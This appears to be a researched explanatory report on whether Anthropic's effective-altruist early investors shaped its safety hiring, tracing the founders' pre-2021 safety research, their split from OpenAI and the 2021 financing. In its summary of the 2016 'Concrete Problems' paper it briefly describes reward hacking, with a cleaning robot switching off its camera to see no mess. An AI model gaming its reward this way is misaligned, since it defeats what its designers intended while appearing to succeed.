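# Effective altruist early investors in Anthropic and their effect on its safety staffing

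## What is the question, and what does one need to know first?

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. It has a reputation for employing an unusual number of people to work on making such models safe. Its first large investments came from people who already feared that AI could end in catastrophe. Several of them supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good.

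Anthropic's early effective altruist investors may have pressed the company to hire safety researchers, or they may have invested because the founders already meant to hire them. The investment and the hiring may also have had a common cause. Founders, funders and many early employees moved in the same fairly small circle of people worried about AI, and they may all have taken their views from it.

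### The company and its early funders

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They were led by Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough, though some also cited personal conflicts. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and by Nolan's account most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion, and the company now has 5,300 employees. It had about 40 in April 2022, so the early investors were funding a very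 small company.

The term "early funders" covers four parties, who invested in 2021, in 2022 or in both years.

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype. He came to fear AI after a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Semafor's April 2023 interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Two months before Anthropic existed, Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described Tallinn as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger from AI.

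Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and left in 2008 to start the software company Asana (Stratechery, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A New York Times article, reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, describes him as the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety.

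The Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in both years. It is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Anthropic's announcements list the center among the investors but do not give the size of its stake.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested in Anthropic in 2022 with Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive. Their group invested about $500 million. FTX collapsed that November.

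Anthropic (2021) also named James McClave and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among its first backers. With Schmidt among them, the first investors were not all members of the effective altruism movement.

### Effective altruism and safety staff

The Centre for Effective Altruism defines effective altruism as a philosophy of combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason" to help others effectively. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this definition before criticising the movement. In practice, its followers have given away a good part of their income and chosen causes by how much good a donation is likely to do. The movement took shape on American and British campuses in the early 2010s. Many of its donors now rank AI risk at or near the top of their list, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

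People disagree about whether Anthropic's founders count as effective altruists, and Dario Amodei's case shows why the label is a poor guide. Semafor described both him and Tallinn as believers in the movement. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) reports that he took the Giving What We Can pledge to give a share of his income to charity, but now says he is not an effective altruist. In 2023 he told a podcast that he shared a number of the movement's ideas and disliked sorting people into tribes. What he calls himself matters less here than whether he already believed, before any investor gave him money, that AI was dangerous and that a company should hire people to deal with the danger.

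"Safety staff" means people whose main work is making AI systems safe or understanding them. A narrow count includes only researchers who work on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) or interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it). A broad count adds people who work on policy, on preventing misuse and on the effects of AI on society. The choice of count changes the answer. When Anthropic announced its second large financing in April 2022, it reported research on interpretability and on making models "helpful and harmless", work that the narrow count covers. It also said that it was building teams for policy and societal impacts, whose members appear only in the broad count.

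Engineers who train large models are harder to classify. Under the definition above, an engineer whose main task is to make a model larger or more capable does not count as safety staff, even if safety researchers later study the model. Nearly everyone at Anthropic would count under the company's own description of its work. It calls itself "an AI safety and research company" and said in 2022 that it would spend the new money on large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety of big models.

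### Financing rounds, shares and board observers

A young company usually raises money in rounds, which are lettered in order. In each round it sells new shares to a group of investors, and a lead investor normally negotiates the terms. Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A, led by Tallinn, on 28 May 2021 and its $580 million Series B, led by Bankman-Fried, in April 2022. An announcement gives only the latest possible date for a deal. By then, investors and founders have been talking for weeks or months, and some of the money may already have arrived.

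A share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's value. A voting share also lets its owner vote on directors and some large decisions. Bankman-Fried's group bought non-voting shares, which don't come with a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes Class A and Class N shares that have the same rights except on voting and conversion. Class N shares have no vote unless the law requires one.

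Even voting shares give an investor only indirect influence over hiring. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and can remove the chief executive, and the chief executive and the managers below decide on staff. An investor who wants more safety researchers has to act through the board, write a condition into the investment deal, or persuade the founders to hire them.

A board observer attends board meetings and can usually speak, but does not vote. Moskovitz held this position at Anthropic. The New York Times called him "a nonvoting board member", which is slightly imprecise because an observer is not a director.

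Much of the power over Anthropic's board now lies with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than with investors or observers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the directors, four of seven by NPR's count. The founders effectively choose the other three. We can't infer from this 2026 arrangement what rights the early funders had when they invested.

### Four explanations

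Selection is the explanation that gives the investors the least credit for the hiring. On this account, investors and founders choose each other because they already agree about safety, and the money does not cause the commitment. Funders can look for a company whose leaders share their fears, and founders can prefer backers who will not push them towards quick profits. Most likely both happen. If selection is the full explanation, Anthropic's founders would have wanted the same safety staff whoever had paid the salaries.

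Pressure means that investors use votes, board seats, persuasion or conditions on their investment to bring about hiring that the founders would not otherwise have done. Persuasion counts because a major shareholder can change a founder's decision just by talking to them, although it leaves less evidence than the other forms of pressure.

An enabling effect lies between the two. The founders already want the safety researchers but cannot get them, and the investor's money or reputation removes the obstacle. The money pays for salaries and for the computing power that researchers need for useful work on a large model. The reputation may reassure a researcher who is nervous about joining an AI company, if the investor is well known for worrying about AI's risks. How much credit the investor deserves depends on whether somebody else would have made the same investment.

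Funders can influence a company years before they invest in it, by shaping the founders' views or the field the founders work in. Tallinn met Dario Amodei through MIRI, according to Semafor, and later offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there. A donor can also affect a company's staffing without meeting its founders, because grants to a research field pay to train people the company later hires.

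More than one of these explanations can be true, and Tallinn's interview with Semafor offers some evidence for several of them. The meetings before 2021 suggest earlier influence. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, which looks like selection by a funder. He then argued for a person he trusted to join the board, which was at least an attempt to gain a way to apply pressure. He said his approach to investing was to "displace money that doesn't care", which fits selection and an enabling effect about equally well. The mix may also differ between funders, since Tallinn had known Amodei for years and may have had a different effect from a group that arrived in 2022 with half a billion dollars.

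The explanations do lead to different expectations about what one should find in the record.

| Observable fact | Selection | Pressure | Enabling effect | Earlier influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' record before the money | Clear safety work and stated concern | Little safety work, or plans that grow once investors appear | Clear concern and plans, without the means to carry them out | Clear concern that begins after contact with the funders or with groups they paid for |
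| Who approached whom | Either side, with agreement on safety from the start | Founders need money and investors set terms | Founders look for money or a useful name for plans they already have | The two sides have known each other for years |
| Powers the investors obtained | Few, because they trust the founders | Votes, board seats or written conditions, and signs of their use | Few, because the money or the name does the work | None needed |
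| Dates of safety hires | From the beginning, following the founders' own plan | After investors ask, or shortly before a deal they might refuse | Soon after money arrives, in roles the founders had already planned | From the beginning, often from groups the funders supported |
| What happened when a funder vanished or objected | Hiring carries on | Hiring slackens when the funder goes, or changes when the funder complains | Hiring slows if nobody replaces the money, and complaints have no effect | Hiring carries on |

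Some rows separate the explanations better than others. Investors' powers are the most useful test of pressure, since it is hard to force a company to act without some power over it, although this test can't detect persuasion. Who made the first approach is less useful evidence. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei, while Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) says Amodei approached Tallinn, among others, in early 2021. Even a firm answer would not settle much, because founders who worry about AI would naturally go first to rich people who share that worry.

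The last row also needs care. A company keeps an investor's money after the investor is gone, so steady hiring after FTX's collapse would not by itself rule out an enabling effect. The early funders' best-known complaints concern the speed of AI development. Tallinn was disappointed in 2023 that Anthropic did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he now wants AI training to stop altogether. Moskovitz said in November 2026 that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Anthropic's response to such complaints is evidence of how much its funders could influence it, but much weaker evidence of whom they could get it to hire.

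Selection and earlier influence predict almost the same things in the last three rows. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how the founders formed their views, and that evidence is mostly recollection.

### What the order of events can show

Dates are the best starting point, because a cause cannot come after its effect. If a founder was publishing safety research in 2016, an investment made in 2021 did not produce that interest. If a safety team was at work before any investor had heard of the company, pressure from investors did not create it.

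The important events are hard to separate because they happened so close together. AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI in December 2020 and launched the company four weeks later. The Series A announcement followed in May 2021, and the company recruited and raised funds at the same time during those five months. Accounts also differ on the founding date. The EA Forum gives May 2021, the month of the announcement, while Anthropic gives the beginning of the year. Using the later date would make the company's founding and its first investment look simultaneous, and would leave out the months in which the first staff arrived.

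An investor can also be partly responsible for hires made before the deal. A founder who hopes to raise money from Tallinn in the spring has a reason to hire safety researchers in the winter, since it is easier to persuade him to invest in a company that already employs them. Conversely, a researcher who joins a month after the investment may have accepted the job long before it, or may fill a post that the founders had planned from the first week.

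The founders' public statements do not resolve this difficulty. In the Series A announcement, Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission", which fits selection, but chief executives tend to praise new investors. At the Nasdaq ceremony in November 2026, he said that an "obsession with safety" had been there from the start. He may well be right, but he was speaking more than five years later, on the day his company went public. Papers and plans from before the founders began looking for money are better evidence, because nobody wrote them with these investors in mind. Cases where a funder and the founders wanted different people hired would also help, because the outcome would show whose wishes counted.

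## What had the founders done about safety before 2021?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published almost five years before Anthropic announced its Series A, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems that they thought people could start working on at once. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the joint lead authors, were then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and both later co-founded Anthropic. The other authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

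### The 2016 research agenda

The authors wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer rewarded it for cleaning and forgot about everything else in the room.
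- Reward hacking: if the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can switch off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object. It has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
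- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is good evidence that Amodei and Olah cared about safety research, but weaker evidence of how much they feared a catastrophe. It argues that talk of superintelligent machines often leads to needless speculation, and it favors studying faults in existing methods. It mentions the work of MIRI, the institute through which Tallinn met Amodei, but describes that work as more philosophical than its own. It does say that it is prudent to prepare for larger accidents as AI systems gain more autonomy.

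Eight years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) still described the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, although they wanted to show its limits. They compared three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects that current frameworks neglect. Two of Anthropic's founders had therefore described in print the kind of research they wanted to see long before they needed funding for it at their own company.

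"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, and Jared Kaplan, another future founder of Anthropic, for discussions and comments. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, supported Christiano with a grant. Two of the early funders therefore already had indirect connections to the paper. That doesn't make either of them responsible for its contents, but it does mean that the founders and funders were no longer strangers by 2016.

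### Safety research and larger models at OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished in March 2026. A year later he, Christiano, Tom Brown and others published a way of training AI systems from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward when the system trains. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. The method was a practical attempt at the oversight problem from the year before, and developers later used the same approach to turn language models into chatbots.

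In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another approach to oversight, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and the judge is a person who could not have found the right answer alone. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of safety research, cites both the proposal and the 2016 paper.

Olah also moved to OpenAI, where he led research on interpretability. In early 2020 he and his colleagues argued that people could understand parts of an image-recognition network by tracing the connections between its artificial neurons. In one example, neurons that respond to wheels and windows feed into a neuron that responds to cars.

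The founders were building more powerful models at the same time. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper called "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that a model's intelligence depends mainly on its scale. This account comes from 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of a long article that Kevin Roose published in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026. In January 2020 Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and others published "scaling laws", formulas for how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later.

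| Founder | Safety or policy work before 2021 | Work on larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joint lead author of the 2016 paper; human preferences; debate | GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3; vice-president of research |
| Chris Olah | Joint lead author of the 2016 paper; led interpretability research | Not an author of the GPT-2, scaling laws or GPT-3 papers |
| Tom Brown | Human preferences | Scaling laws; first author of the GPT-3 paper |
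| Jared Kaplan | Discussed the 2016 paper with its authors | First author of the scaling laws paper; GPT-3 |
| Sam McCandlish | Not an author of the safety papers above | Scaling laws; GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | Co-led the language model project |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy | Co-author of the GPT-3 paper |

Daniela Amodei's title comes from Fortune (2025), and her part in the language project from Hagey and Jin. Under the narrow count of safety staff, Olah would easily qualify, but Dario Amodei probably would not have by 2020, since he was running research for the whole company. Clark and Daniela Amodei would appear only in the broad count. As a group, the founders had spent at least as much effort on making models larger as on making them safe.

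Amodei had a safety argument for the larger models. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values, which small models could not do. He also thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but hold back the result, to allow time to make the model safe before competitors caught up. Critics reply that competitors learned from GPT-3 what to build, which left everyone with less time. Their complaint has some merit and affects how much credit the founders deserve for safety. It matters less for explaining where Anthropic's staffing came from, because both sides describe Amodei as already wanting safety researchers and very large models in the same organisation.

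Amodei's caution also caused problems for OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards", or findings that could do harm if they spread, while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research openly. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that it might amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. That worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. The profile appeared in August 2026, long after the events, so the details may be exaggerated. But if the account is even roughly right, Amodei's team put its fears ahead of a very large investment before he had any investors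 of his own.

### Why they left OpenAI

All seven founders announced their departure at a company meeting in December 2020. Most accounts of their reasons appeared years later, and many came from people who had worked with one side or the other.

The most common explanation, which people familiar with the matter gave Semafor in 2023, is that the founders thought OpenAI cared too little about safety. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, add that the founders worried that OpenAI under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was concentrating on products and giving less weight to safety research. The former employees who spoke to Nolan in November 2026 said that the group also did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology.

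In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) describes Amodei's distrust of Altman as hard to separate from his fear of catastrophe. Amodei thought that Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and that he told people whatever would win their agreement. Because Amodei believed that AI could devastate civilisation, he saw this behaviour as a danger to everyone. In another industry, it might have been ordinary, if unpleasant, for a chief executive.

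龙 summarises two disputes between Amodei and Altman from Roose's article. The first was mainly about honesty. During the private trial of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer one. The second was about what a company should give up for safety. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Amodei thought OpenAI would most likely keep this promise by letting the other project take it over, and he did not want Microsoft to be able to veto that. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree.

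In 2017 OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its main backer, was withdrawing. According to Hagey and Jin, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. He took the idea from a presentation on international coordination by an adviser Amodei had hired. Amodei was appalled and considered resigning. Roose's sources describe an auction among governments and attribute the plan to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

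That December, Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would intensify an arms race and might lead to human rights abuses. Participants may now remember the plan differently, but the email was written at the time. In it, Amodei objected to a source of money because of what the funders might do with AI, three years before he had to choose funders himself.

Hagey and Jin give the most detail on the personal conflict. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contribution, and he was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to see Barack Obama without him. He and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language model project. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. Brockman then wrote a review accusing Daniela Amodei of creating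 bureaucracy to get her way, and she answered it point by point. When Altman came to Dario Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

Neither the personal quarrels nor the argument about safety was a disguise for the other. Someone who thinks his superiors are untrustworthy has a safety reason to want more power, and he may also want it for its own sake. The quarrels explain much of why the group left, but they don't explain what sort of company it founded.

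Hagey and Jin report that in a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. Safety research was thus a large part of his idea of a good AI company before Anthropic existed.

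Amodei may have had investors in mind when he wrote the memo. Before they resigned, the seven were already discussing in a secret Slack group which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many chips they would need, according to 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another report on Roose's article. People about to ask for money have a reason to make their plans sound attractive. Still, the memo agrees with what Amodei had published in 2016 and argued in 2017, when he had no company for Tallinn or Moskovitz to invest in.

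### Effective altruism and the future funders

Amodei had ties to the world of his later funders well before he worked in AI. In June 2010, as a physics student at Princeton, he wrote a guest post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had helped to found. In the post, *My donation for 2009*, he explained that he had been giving to organisations in poor countries since 2006, had come across GiveWell in 2008 and had just given $10,000 through it. He had also discussed the decision at length with GiveWell's staff.

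The post doesn't mention AI, but it shows Amodei comparing charities in a way many effective altruists would recognise. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a charity that improves vaccine delivery, could prevent an infant's death for about $545, and that Stop TB, which supplies tuberculosis drugs to governments, could prevent a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei judged an adult's death to be two or three times as bad as an infant's, which made Stop TB better value by his own estimate. He still chose VillageReach, because fewer things could go wrong between his donation and a vaccinated child.

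Dario Amodei later became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and only after that did he reject the movement's label. His sister told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. By then, Bankman-Fried's fraud had made the label a liability. Even so, all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Amodei's donations and friendships are more informative about the period before 2021 than what he has called himself since.

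Those friendships connected the founders indirectly to Moskovitz's money. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Hao explains that this partnership became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell (2012) published notes of a conversation that December with eight people, including Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, who later wrote the 2016 paper with three others. By early 2016 Amodei, his sister and her fiancé, Karnofsky, shared a house in San Francisco. Hagey and Jin describe Karnofsky and Dario Amodei arguing there with Brockman about how much to tell the public about AI. Both thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions.

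In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year. Good Ventures lists the same grant, which connects it directly to Moskovitz and Tuna. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and could spend the money as it wished. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which he thought was promising, and for closer study of future policy problems.

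Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money itself. OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations trying to build very powerful AI, because it thought such organisations would shape the whole field. It also planned to check whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy was deliberately trying to buy influence over an AI company's safety work, and it considered that a good use of charitable money.

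At the end of the same announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Such ties usually raise concerns about favouritism, but these also complicate the idea that funders influenced the founders. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, a rival laboratory, as the organisations most worth its attention, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". The announcement does not say what Amodei advised about this grant, but he was at least as well placed to influence the funder's view of AI as the funder was to influence his.

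The grant can't have given Amodei his interest in safety, because he and Olah published their research agenda nine months before it, when neither of them worked at OpenAI. The money may have helped the later safety research there, including the work on human preferences that appeared in June 2017. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Mathews and Goldman note, but the position didn't enable him to settle the quarrels over safety and leadership, and his future colleagues at Anthropic left while he was a director.

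Tallinn's connection with Amodei is harder to date. Semafor reports that they were introduced through MIRI before Amodei worked at Google, which would put their meeting before the 2016 paper. Tallinn already saw AI as a threat to humanity, and MIRI existed largely to persuade people of that. These conversations may well have helped persuade Amodei, or he may have come to MIRI's circle because he was already worried. The published record doesn't show which came first. His 2016 paper shows at most a partial conversion, since he and his co-authors took up several of the problems that worried MIRI but studied them by experiment. Tallinn later offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, but nothing came of it.

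Amodei's charitable interests in the 2010 post were all in global health, but by the 2016 paper he was leading a safety agenda. Between the two, he knew Karnofsky, had probably met Tallinn, and talked with people who were thinking about similar problems. That circle as a whole likely influenced him during those years, at least in the weak sense that people who discuss a danger tend to take it more seriously. There is much less reason to credit a particular funder. By the time Anthropic needed investors in 2021, Amodei had been working on safety for at least five years, and two of the people with money to invest had known him or his closest associates for much of that time.

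Bankman-Fried does not fit this pattern. He founded FTX only in 2019, and Hao describes him as a newcomer among the movement's billionaires around the time of Anthropic's launch. By then the founders had already written their safety papers, built GPT-3 and resigned from OpenAI. He is therefore very unlikely to have given them the idea of working on safety, whatever he contributed to Anthropic's safety staffing in 2022.

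## Who chose whom in the 2021 financing?

On 28 May 2021, about five months after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A led by Tallinn. The other investors it named were James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt. It also mentioned unnamed "others" and didn't say how much any investor had paid.

Tallinn probably supplied well under the full $124 million. Semafor reported that he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups by 2023, which would be hard to reconcile with a single payment close to the full amount. A lead investor doesn't have to provide most of the money. Three of the five named investors had a clear connection with AI risk before the deal, but without individual figures, the announcement doesn't show how much of the round came from people who feared AI.

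| Investor | Connection with AI risk before May 2021 | Reason for investing, and when the investor gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Strong. He had funded work on AI safety for years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute | To keep out investors who don't care about safety (2023); to earn money for AI safety donations (2025) |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Strong. He and Cari Tuna were the main funders of Open Philanthropy | To promote safety (2026) |
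| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Strong, to judge from its name and its links with effective altruism | None in the announcement |
| Eric Schmidt | Weak. His public work on AI was mostly about defence and competition with China | None in the announcement |
| James McClave | Unclear | None in the announcement |

Schmidt had chaired two government committees on technology and defence. The founders still took his money, so they can't have required every investor to share their fears. McClave's motives are harder to guess. According to the EA Forum, he, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research all invested again in 2022.

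Some accounts mention an earlier seed round, the small first sale of shares that many startups hold before a Series A, but the sources for it are weak. Anthropic did not mention one when it announced the $124 million, and another version of the EA Forum entry on the company calls the Series A its first round. Tallinn, who was in a position to know, called it "the initial round" in 2025. On current evidence, Anthropic's first investors were those in the Series A. Any earlier investor would have chosen the company on even less evidence than Tallinn had.

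### Two accounts of the first contact

Tallinn and Dario Amodei had known each other for years, and it is unclear which of them first brought up the new company.

Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn in 2023, reported that Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and contacted him immediately. Forbes.kz, retelling a Forbes article in November 2026, reported that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and turned to Tallinn, among others.

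If Semafor is right, Tallinn chose Amodei before there was much of a company to assess and before Amodei had hired a safety team. He relied on what he knew of Amodei from their meetings at OpenAI. This would be a clear case of a funder selecting a founder. It would also make pressure less likely, since a founder who gets an unprompted offer of money is in a good position to refuse any conditions attached to it.

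In the Forbes version, Amodei was asking for money he needed. That would have given an investor in Tallinn's place more bargaining power and a better chance to ask for particular hires. Amodei may still have chosen his investors, depending on whom else he asked. He probably wanted sympathetic backers if he mostly approached donors who worried about AI, but probably just wanted the money if he approached every large investor in Silicon Valley and Tallinn happened to be one of them.

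The two accounts may well describe different conversations. Tallinn could have written to Amodei in December 2020, when the founders announced their departure, and received a request for money in January or February. According to Kevin Roose's sources, the founders had been discussing where to find money before they resigned, so they may already have had Tallinn in mind when he got in touch. Where the accounts do conflict, Semafor's is the better source, because its reporter spoke to Tallinn two years after the events, while the Forbes.kz article is a retelling from more than five years after them.

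Tallinn declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei discussed. If he asked for safety researchers as a condition of investing, he probably did so in these early conversations. Neither account mentions such a request.

### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Tallinn told Semafor that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". A startup sells a limited number of shares in each round, so any that an investor worried about safety buys can't go to one interested only in profit. The company then has owners who are less likely to rush it into releasing something dangerous.

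The argument works only if the company would have raised the money anyway. In that case, Tallinn's investment changes who owns the company but has little effect on how fast AI develops. Otherwise, his money creates another competitor. Tallinn saw this problem and told Semafor he had been of two minds. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also saw "proliferation", because one more company would add to the competition and might speed everyone up.

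He had already seen how little this strategy could achieve. He invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board, but Google bought the company outright in 2014. By 2023 he thought the whole strategy had failed.

How much credit Tallinn deserves for Anthropic's safety staff also depends on whether others would have invested in his place. If they would have, Anthropic would have paid the same researchers without his money. If not, he deserves part of the credit for the whole safety team and, by the same reasoning, part of the blame for the models the company went on to build.

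In an online discussion in 2025, Tallinn, who led the round, said that the founders could have raised the same amount without him. He thought it plausible, though unclear to him, that being able to point to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic attract its first recruits. His critics were asking what good his investment had done, so if he had demanded safety hires and got them, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

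His second stated reason for investing in AI companies was to spend the proceeds on AI safety. The amount he gives away depends on how rich he is, and he thinks his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly. Shares in AI companies should gain value in that situation, so they work a little like insurance. He admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives very soon, he may not get the money out in time to give it away.

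An investor with this second motive needs the company to become valuable, whoever it hires. Tallinn may have had this motive in 2021, or he may have come to see the investment this way after it had grown. Semafor's 2023 article mentions only the hope of steering the technology towards safety.

He recalled hesitating to invest because doing so would signal approval, and discussing the decision around that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. He didn't report what they advised. He wrote that a world in which he had refused does not seem obviously better to him.

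### Moskovitz and the advice he may have received

"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", Moskovitz told The New York Times in November 2026, in the article that Jacobine reproduced. The newspaper reported that he had donated to OpenAI early on and had fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. Anthropic's founders had recently left OpenAI with much the same complaint, so he had an obvious reason to back them.

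Moskovitz made the statement on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he wanted to distance himself from the company, and it may be neater than what he thought five years earlier. But it does fit Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which the grantmaker described as a way to gain influence over an AI company's safety work. That precedent also makes his statement ambiguous between selection and pressure. He could equally have meant to promote safety by helping a careful company exist or by pushing that company to be more careful than it would otherwise have been.

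Some people also believe that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, based on one sentence in a footnote to a 2025 essay by a critic of Anthropic. The critic did not date or describe the advice, and he warned readers that the essay was not a balanced analysis. Tallinn corrected a different part of the same footnote, which had wrongly placed Bankman-Fried in the first round. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, but did not mention this one.

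The claim is plausible, since Karnofsky helped to run Moskovitz's giving. He and Daniela Amodei were engaged by 2017 and have since married. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

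If Karnofsky did advise Moskovitz, it is hard to say who chose whom. Karnofsky was in the family of two of the founders, had lived with both of them, and had taken technical advice from Dario Amodei for years. Moskovitz would have been choosing Anthropic partly on the advice of someone whose opinion of AI companies Amodei had helped to form. That would be a serious conflict of interest, and it would mean that the founders influenced Moskovitz at least as much as he influenced them.

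### What the founders wanted from their investors

In the same 2025 discussion, Tallinn gave the clearest account of the founders' side. He thought they "just did not want the VC profit-motive" to play a big part in their initial strategy. Venture capital (VC) funds invest in young companies in the hope of a large return. They have to pay back their own investors, normally within about ten years, so they have good reason to want products and customers early.

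Tallinn called this his "model" of the founders, meaning that he was inferring what they wanted rather than repeating something they had told him. He had negotiated with them, so he was well placed to judge, but this is still one investor's opinion of other people's motives.

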